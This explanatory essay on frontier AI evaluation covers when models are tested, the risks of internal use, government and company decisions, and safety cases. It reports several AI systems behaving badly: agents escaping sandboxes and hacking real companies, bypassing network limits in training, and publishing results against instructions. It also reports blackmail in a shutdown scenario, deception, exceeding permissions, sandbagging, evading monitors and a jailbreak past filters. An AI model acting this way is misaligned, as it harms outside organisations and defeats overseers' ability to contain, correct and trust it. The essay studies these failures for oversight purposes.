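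AI-written tests would make tracking progress cheaper, but people would still have to attempt the tasks if testers wanted to measure difficulty in human hours. People would also have to check that the tests measured what they were supposed to, partly because a model could hide an ability by writing tests that missed it. Timing is also a problem. METR included test design among its tasks because it is part of AI research, so by the time models can reliably design tests that experts find useful, they will already have one of the abilities the tests were meant to warn about.

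## Is release the right moment to test?

Even a test that is hard enough for the newest model can come too late. Developers have organised most of their testing around public release, but an advanced AI model can harm people who have never used it, even while it is still inside the company that built it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that testing before release suits ordinary products, such as cars that are crash-tested and toys that are checked for choking hazards, because the main danger is to the customer.

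### Use inside the company

Internal deployment means a company's own staff use a model, before or without public release. They often have it for months before customers do, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes three ways internal use differs from customer use: the company configures the model differently, gives it privileged access to internal systems, and relies on it for higher-stakes work, such as building the next model.

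A test tied to release would never cover a model that a company decides not to release. According to OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that an internal model called Model 2 was more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company would not release it.

METR names three dangers that begin before release: theft, misuse by insiders, and harmful action by the model itself. A thief needs only the parameters, which training produces, so METR considers training harder to undo than deployment. A company can end misuse by customers or staff by switching a model off, but the parameters are still worth stealing. Even a restricted release creates opportunities for unauthorized access. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reports that within days of Mythos Preview's limited release,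 Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached the model through a supplier's systems. Anthropic can cut off that kind of access once it finds out, but it could not switch off a stolen copy.

Insiders are hard to guard against because they have legitimate access, and some use model versions without the usual refusals. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives the example of an employee who uses such a model to organise a large cyberattack. The danger is greater if the insiders run the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) mentions the concern that internal models could concentrate power within a company, without outside oversight. A capability test can show how much someone could do with a model, but not who has access to it or whether a colleague would notice misuse.

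The third danger comes from models that help to build their successors. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's code. A model in that position could change the code that researchers use for experiments, or hide an inconvenient result. According to Transformer, this is more likely to happen because a model pursues its instructions too single-mindedly than because it aims to do harm. Small changes are hard to catch in research because nobody knows the right answer in advance. If they made the next model less trustworthy, a test at release would come too late to prevent it.

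In February and March 2026, METR had access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it robust against serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected them to become better at this within months. The companies could redact private information or leave the exercise without anyone being told, so the findings are probably not the harshest an assessor could have reached.

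### The July 2026 incidents

By the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during the ExploitGym hacking test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

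The agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. Most already had an answer that would have earned full marks, but kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI's version of the test marked their work. A few agents recognised that the others were attacking real systems and refused to take part.

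An internal research model mainly caused the incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI at first called the research model a "pre-release model", but explained a week later that it had never intended to release that model (OpenAI, 2026). A stricter test at release therefore could not have prevented the incident.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the intrusion. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how significant that discovery was. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the models' reasoning for these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion.

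OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three outside organisations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

The cause this time was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a connection had been left open. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, and they got into the real systems with basic techniques. In four of the six runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company.

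The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped, although later than Anthropic would have liked. One incident per model is weak evidence that newer models behave better.

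In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but a month later it gave more weight to the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that, besides poor security, the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on and were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. OpenAI's agents were also willing to do such harm. The two companies' cases therefore have more in common than it first appeared, but OpenAI's is more worrying because its agents defeated a barrier meant to contain them.

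### Testing can be dangerous too

Both companies had good reason to run these models without their usual safeguards, since testers remove refusals and filters to measure a model's full ability. But this also removes much of what keeps the model in check, so the set-up that best reveals a dangerous ability is also one of the most dangerous ways to run the model. After the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings during the ExploitGym test.

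Hacking tests add to the risk because they reward a model for persisting and getting around obstacles, and because testers run them so many times. Anthropic's six harmful runs were about one in every 23,500. A random check of 300 transcripts would have had little more than a 1 per cent chance of including any of the six.

Safety and realism also conflict. A sealed environment protects outsiders, but models may recognise that it is artificial and behave differently. A live internet connection makes the test more realistic but allows the model to do real damage. The UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Telling a model that nothing around it is real does not solve the problem, since Anthropic's models used that assurance as a reason to attack.

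Anthropic now asks outside testers to give the model instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment that may be false. It also asks them to check that each task has a solution, have the model look for weaknesses in its own enclosure under close supervision, and use a monitor that can stop a run in progress. These precautions address the known causes of the summer's incidents. But the first test of a new model still takes place before anyone knows what it can do, so the enclosure has to be strong enough for a model more capable than its developers expected.

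OpenAI soon had another failure, this time during training. On 20 September 2026, an agent assigned to find information in a stored copy of the web got stuck and looked for a way to the live internet. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, starting with the capital of France. In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough to run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

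The questions did no harm, but OpenAI paused all training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found no easy way onto the internet that OpenAI's monitors would have missed, but they found several previously unknown flaws, including ways out of the enclosures, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI repaired what it could and resumed on 1 October, with no live internet access for frontier models during training. Three weeks later, the research groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

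### Changes after release

A test result describes a model as it was on the day of the test, but the model, its tools and its safeguards can all change after release. Somebody may write better software to run it, as the Naptime project did for GPT-4 Turbo. A customer may connect it to a company's email, or to laboratory equipment that did not exist at the time of the test. Further training can bring out abilities that the original tests missed, as it did in Taylor and colleagues' contest. All of these changes can happen without any action by the developer, who may not hear about them.

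A developer that keeps a model's parameters to itself can still watch how people use the model after release, add a filter or withdraw the product. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable over fears about hacking. Two weeks later the company brought the model back with an extra safeguard, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*.

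None of this works for an open-weight model. Anyone who has downloaded it can remove its safeguards, train it on dangerous material and share the result, and the developer cannot take it back. When OpenAI delayed its own open-weight model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests because it could not recall the parameters once they were out, according to a Greek report, Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. Testers of an open-weight model therefore have to consider what people might do with it over several years, using tools and training methods that don't exist yet. A generous safety margin matters more here than for a model the developer can still change.

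### Testing at several points

The usual reply is that developers should test more than once, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023. METR wants companies at least to test for dangerous abilities before many of their staff start using a model, and to avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly meets this standard. A model that reaches its High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

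OpenAI described a fuller system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sealed environments and monitoring. Once employees start using the model, it can reach the company's code, its internal messages and more of the internet. Isolation is less useful at that point, so OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour and on controls over what it may do.

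The company can also now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the announcement. That is a large improvement on two and a half hours, if someone gives the order promptly.

A review before staff use the model is valuable because the company can still refuse the model access to its code. It would not have helped with the September incident, which happened earlier, during training. At that stage a developer has only forecasts and early snapshots of the model. Snapshots tend to understate what the finished model will do, partly because nobody has yet built good tools for the model, so a reassuring early result deserves less trust than a later one. Each extra round of testing also takes time and creates another opportunity for something to escape.

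Internal deployment is not a single event either. A company may give a model a few permissions in March and many more in June without changing the model. In its investigation of the four companies, METR dealt with this by assessing all of each company's use of AI agents at regular intervals, rather than one model at a time. Such assessments would complement reviews of individual models.

The larger weakness of OpenAI's system is that OpenAI itself decides whether a model passes. A committee of its foundation's board oversees the decisions, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company has begun to let outside assessors examine some unreleased models and training runs. But the public learns about internal models late, if at all. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and published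 them online. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose this, and in the meantime it celebrated the same model's mathematical success.

The law doesn't yet do much to help. California's SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but it sets no minimum standard, and companies may file their regular reports privately. Transformer quotes a legal commentator who thinks the Hugging Face break-in would not have been a reportable incident under California, New York or Illinois law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies must give the US regulator detailed plans and results before and during trials, long before a drug goes on sale.

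### What a test at release still adds

METR criticizes release testing but concedes that such tests are probably necessary and can prevent many harms. Release expands access to a model from a few thousand employees, whom the company can identify and dismiss, to millions of strangers. The risk of misuse by customers, especially for help with weapons or cybercrime, still rises most sharply at release.

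Release is also the first time testers can examine the finished product. Earlier tests use a model that may still change and often lacks its filters and standard instructions. Given how much ChatGPT's ordinary set-up reduced attacks in OpenAI's experiment, results for the bare model may be a poor guide to how the product will behave. Testers need to check separately whether the safeguards work and whether customers can get around them.

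Governments also have the most influence at release, because companies want to sell their models. In June 2026 President Trump asked AI companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release. Compliance was voluntary, but the Los Angeles Times' *Another bot from a top AI company escapes and hacks multiple firms* describes the result as an informal licensing system in which leading American companies wait for the government's approval. If a company uses a model only internally, there is no release for the government to delay.

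## Have evaluation results changed decisions?

Even a well-timed test protects people only if somebody acts on the result. Test results have clearly influenced some important decisions about AI models, but it is hard to say by how much. A company might have added the same safeguards without the test, and officials don't always give their reasons. Three decisions between May 2025 and September 2026 have enough of a public record to examine.

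### Anthropic's stronger safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The third, ASL-3, was mainly for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's parameters.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Its tests had not established that the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the company could no longer rule it out. Filters checked customers' requests and the model's answers and blocked material about these weapons. Anthropic considers the cost to the company reasonable and notes that some competitors have since installed similar filters.

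Anthropic made this decision alone. The model still went on sale, so the tests changed the conditions of its release but did not prevent it. The tests may not be the only reason for the safeguards, since staff must have started building the filters before the final results came in. An ambiguous result was enough for Anthropic to switch the filters on because the company could tolerate being wrong about whether they were needed.

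### The suspension of Claude Fable, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was offered only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. In the month before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of staff working on safeguards against hacking. It also set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless.

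Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. It did this through export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

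The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have.

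Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it also reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

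This was the most forceful of the three interventions. The government acted because outsiders found a weakness in a safeguard after release, not because of a capability evaluation. Before the launch, testers from the US government, AISI and private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. They had found no general way around them, and their work did not prevent the suspension.

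Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass must be before a government steps in. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to find. The Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is sound.

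Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that this dispute influenced the June order. But because the order came without reasons, people may suspect that it did, and a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dispel.

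### OpenAI's delay of Astra, August to September 2026

The delay of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a capability evaluation triggering a response that a company had planned in advance. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. It also told the US government about the delay without being asked. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading company had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks.

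The pause was narrower than OpenAI's policy might suggest. The Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security, but work that met the new requirements could continue. This may have been consistent with the policy, since in August OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it confirmed the classification on 1 September, it had also decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

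OpenAI itself made that judgment. Its framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves the company's leaders a lot of discretion. The first version of the framework, from 2023, had a more definite rule that allowed release only if OpenAI rated the risk remaining after safeguards "medium" or below.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning, and changed the product in the meantime. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. It could release Astra this quickly partly because it had been strengthening the same kinds of safeguards with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as High for hacking.

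Most of the experts quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* welcomed the pause. One of them, John Strand, who owns a security company, objected that AI companies had warned for more than a year that safeguards were needed but had not installed them, and said someone else should hold the companies to account. Another, Nick Mo, thought restrictions on legitimate customers would achieve little because criminals were already using modified open-weight models.

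It is also unclear how much of the delay the test caused. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had played no part in the incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 18 August the largest planned training run was still on hold and Astra's workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. The largest planned run restarted on 28 August. The test result probably influenced OpenAI more because the company had just seen its agents attack a real business.

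### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

By contrast, six months before the Astra decision, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause the development and release of its models if it could not install the safeguards its policy required. It made this change in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless an escape clause applies | No promise to pause |
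| ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | Model can fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work | Model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Public account of overall risk | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |

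Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, although Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

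Anthropic's reasons included ambiguous test results, slow government action and the difficulty of building some future safeguards alone. It also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic also had an incentive to misjudge its own models, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in their analysis for GovAI, because under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. For example, if the 16 researchers surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 had said that the model could replace an entry-level colleague, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. They said it could not, and later that month the company replaced the threshold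 with the more demanding one in the table.

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A pause would have damaged the company's business, so outsiders would have taken it seriously as a sign of danger. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would have much less effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

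Still, their overall view of the new policy improved as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The Risk Reports cover some internal models as well as public ones, and explain why the company decided to proceed. But Anthropic writes the reports, sets its own goals and usually decides what to redact. It has to submit a report to outside reviewers only in limited circumstances.

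The defenders are right that a promise that isn't credible offers little protection. But people outside the company had used the promise to judge how seriously it took its own thresholds, and a more candid policy doesn't give them another way to do that. The Astra delay doesn't settle the argument, because OpenAI could build the protections it wanted within weeks and lost little ground to its competitors while doing so. Anthropic was concerned about safeguards that might take years or need a government's help, and a company that had to wait for those would lose far more ground.

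### Government testing in the United States

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and mainly tests whether models can help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give it access to their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware, but it had no permanent basis in law. It isn't clear from that total how many assessments changed a release.

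On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which added a second system for models with advanced hacking ability. Under the order, agencies develop a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

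Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory and a later one allowed 90 days for it. Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

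The administration finalised the details by the beginning of August but kept them confidential. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or even say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed anything about the release.

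Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass a published hacking test, but that doesn't explain why the public can't see who makes the decision or by what rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody independent can catch its mistakes. It proposes having federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the models instead, and publishing the criteria for trusted partners.

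The government has more influence than the order implies. Ten days after Trump signed it, officials used export controls to take Fable off the market. OpenAI also initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to. Altman said he disliked "the government picking the customers", though he did not object to extensive testing. Companies therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary review, even though they can't know what result would prompt the government to intervene.

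### What the laws require

American state laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and report problems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), they will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold.

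A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), but the audits don't begin until 2028. None of these duties requires a model to pass a test before release.

An evaluation result could still have some legal force in California, where a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. If the framework promised to withhold a model above a certain threshold, releasing that model would be a violation. But companies write their own frameworks and can revise them, so the law gives them a reason to promise less. A state would also not necessarily enforce a commitment in Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal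 duties, as GovAI points out.

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a developer to add safeguards if the Commission's own evaluation raises serious concern. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that doesn't comply. These powers apply from August 2026.

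In Europe, a test result can lead to a legal order that keeps a model off the market, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before a launch. Companies may sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and under that code the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets itself. In the United States, bills that would let the government block dangerous models have not passed, and the Fable order relied on export law that Congress had not written for this purpose.

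### Does inaction become normal?

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that people may learn to ignore alarming test results if such results keep appearing and companies keep releasing the models anyway. His example is OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. Either o1's results showed a serious danger and its release was a scandal, or they only pointed to dangers in later models and testers should have said so more plainly. Leicht favours the second explanation. He expects opponents of regulation to use the harmless releases as evidence against later warnings, including justified ones.

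Incentives add to the problem. Frightening results attract publicity and can advertise a product, since a model that is good at breaking into computers is probably good at programming. But a result that triggers a pause is very expensive, so a developer benefits most from a result that impresses customers and falls just short of the threshold for a pause. Leicht also points out that some testing organisations share funders with groups that lobby for mandatory tests, which makes it easy for opponents to question the testers' motives.

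The Astra release provides some support for his argument. On launch day, OpenAI disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and promised to keep investigating. Readers who see several such announcements will reasonably conclude that worrying findings are a normal part of a product launch.

Testing can change how a model is released even when it doesn't stop the release. Opus 4 and Astra both reached the public with safeguards that they probably would not have had without testing. Officials have also kept responding to warnings after hearing many of them. The Trump administration had presented its renaming of the AI Safety Institute as a move away from regulation, but it issued an order creating a new testing system after Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Tom's Hardware considers those findings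 the clear reason for the order.

That finding was unusually persuasive because software makers could check the flaws for themselves. A high score on biology questions is much easier to dismiss, and nobody can safely demonstrate a biological threat in the same way. Leicht's warning is therefore most serious for biological weapons, where test results may look alarming for years without any visible harm.

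He proposes that testers should make a recommendation, which could be anything from no release to release without limits, and should say whether their concern is the current model or a later one. People could later check whether a warning had been justified. The proposal would work best if somebody other than the developer chose the testers, because testers who rely on a company for access might hesitate to recommend against a release.

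### When results have moved decisions

Test results have had the most effect when a company had already decided how it would respond and could carry out the response by itself, with downsides it could tolerate. Even an uncertain result was then enough to prompt the response, as with Opus 4 and, in August, with Astra. Results also had more effect when people could see the danger in real software or had just lived through an incident.

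Governments can impose burdens that a company would not choose, but the US government did so with Fable on disputed evidence and without a published standard. None of these decisions kept a leading model off the market for many months. Anthropic made the only promise that might have done so, but withdrew it before any test result had forced the company to choose whether to keep it.

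## What must developers show besides capability results?

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the model met its Critical threshold for hacking, so it could not defend the release by saying the model was too weak to do harm. It had to argue that Astra would not attack anyone on its own initiative and that the company's protections would stop customers from using it for attacks.

In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to do dangerous things would fail within a year. Lawrence Chan of METR said developers would then have to argue that a model can't do dangerous things while people are watching it very closely.

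Developers need different evidence to show that a model will not do harm than to show that something would stop the harm. The first claim depends on the model's tendencies, so it fails if a thief retrains the model. The second depends on filters, monitors, locks and staff, and it fails if an attacker or the model itself can get past them. Developers of very capable models usually need both. In the April 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic says that a developer worried about sabotage by its own models may at first rely mainly on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the developer to add limits on what the models can access, review of their code, monitoring, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive people.

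### What goes into a safety case

A safety case has to set out its evidence and assumptions as well as its argument. Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Its safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** Selling access will not make such an attack significantly more likely.
- **Argument:** An attacker could get the dangerous help only by defeating the product's filters or stealing the model's parameters, and both are very difficult.
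- **Evidence:** Specialists tried to defeat the filters, and others tried to break into the company.
- **Assumptions:** There is no other way to get the help, the specialists were as good as real attackers, and the filters will stay on.

Writing down the assumptions gives critics specific claims to challenge. Anthropic's policy now calls for a "strong argument" of this kind at each capability threshold, instead of fixed levels of protection. This lets a developer choose the best protection available, but Anthropic admits that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good argument. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

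### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still relied on inability. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming while the company used it internally. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and situational awareness, which means understanding what it is and the circumstances it is running in.
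2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing the model with an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage it. DeepMind tested the model on substitute tasks to support the second premise.

The second premise has a backup, because a lack of situational awareness would be enough to support the conclusion even if the tests of stealth were wrong. Suppose the tests of stealth and the tests of situational awareness each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1 per cent. But a model that deliberately underperformed could distort the results of both, which could raise that chance to nearly 10 per cent.

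*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging. The team of six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case, using a method developed for safety-critical systems. They set out to show that the model was unsafe to use, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

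Their most damaging objection is to the first premise. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither incident required exceptional stealth, because one change reached a sensitive system and the ordinary checks failed.

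The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were both accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that its case was about deliberate scheming. But the CrowdStrike example is enough to make the premise doubtful, because a misaligned model that could push through one such update would not have to hide for long.

The reviewers also thought the test results gave DeepMind's case less support than it needed. They rated the results as moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do the tasks in the tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in actual use. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", or said whether "internal deployment" covered a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also had no clear expiry date, even though developers are trying to increase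 situational awareness because it makes products more useful.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything. If it was only a research exercise, some of these criticisms would matter less. They praised the company for publishing it and blamed most of the gaps on the state of the field. The review also shows the advantage of the format, since outsiders could find the weak premise without access to the model because DeepMind had written its premises down.

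### Evidence that a model will not do harm

In one propensity test, Anthropic gave models the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had tried repeatedly to get this result, closing off the model's other options. The experiment therefore showed that the model would blackmail someone in some circumstances, but not how often it would do so in normal use.

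Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended it as a way to educate people about the risk. But a 2025 AISI report, described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. A good control would be an otherwise identical situation in which the model has nothing to gain from misbehaving. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a model is pursuing a goal of its own or just continuing the story they have given it.

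Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because each test covers only a few situations and models often recognise when they are being tested. Results can also depend heavily on which tests researchers choose. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, OpenAI found in 2025 that Claude 4 models did either especially well or especially badly on tests for scheming, depending on the subset used.

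Records of real work avoid some of these problems. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), researchers assessed four AI companies, giving little weight to propensity benchmarks and relying more on actual incidents. They found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, they knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Such records are better evidence than staged tests, but they include only the incidents somebody noticed.

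Training records can help explain such behaviour. If training rewarded a model for looking successful, a developer has reason to expect deception even when tests find none. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly put the preferences of the system grading them above users' instructions as training went on.

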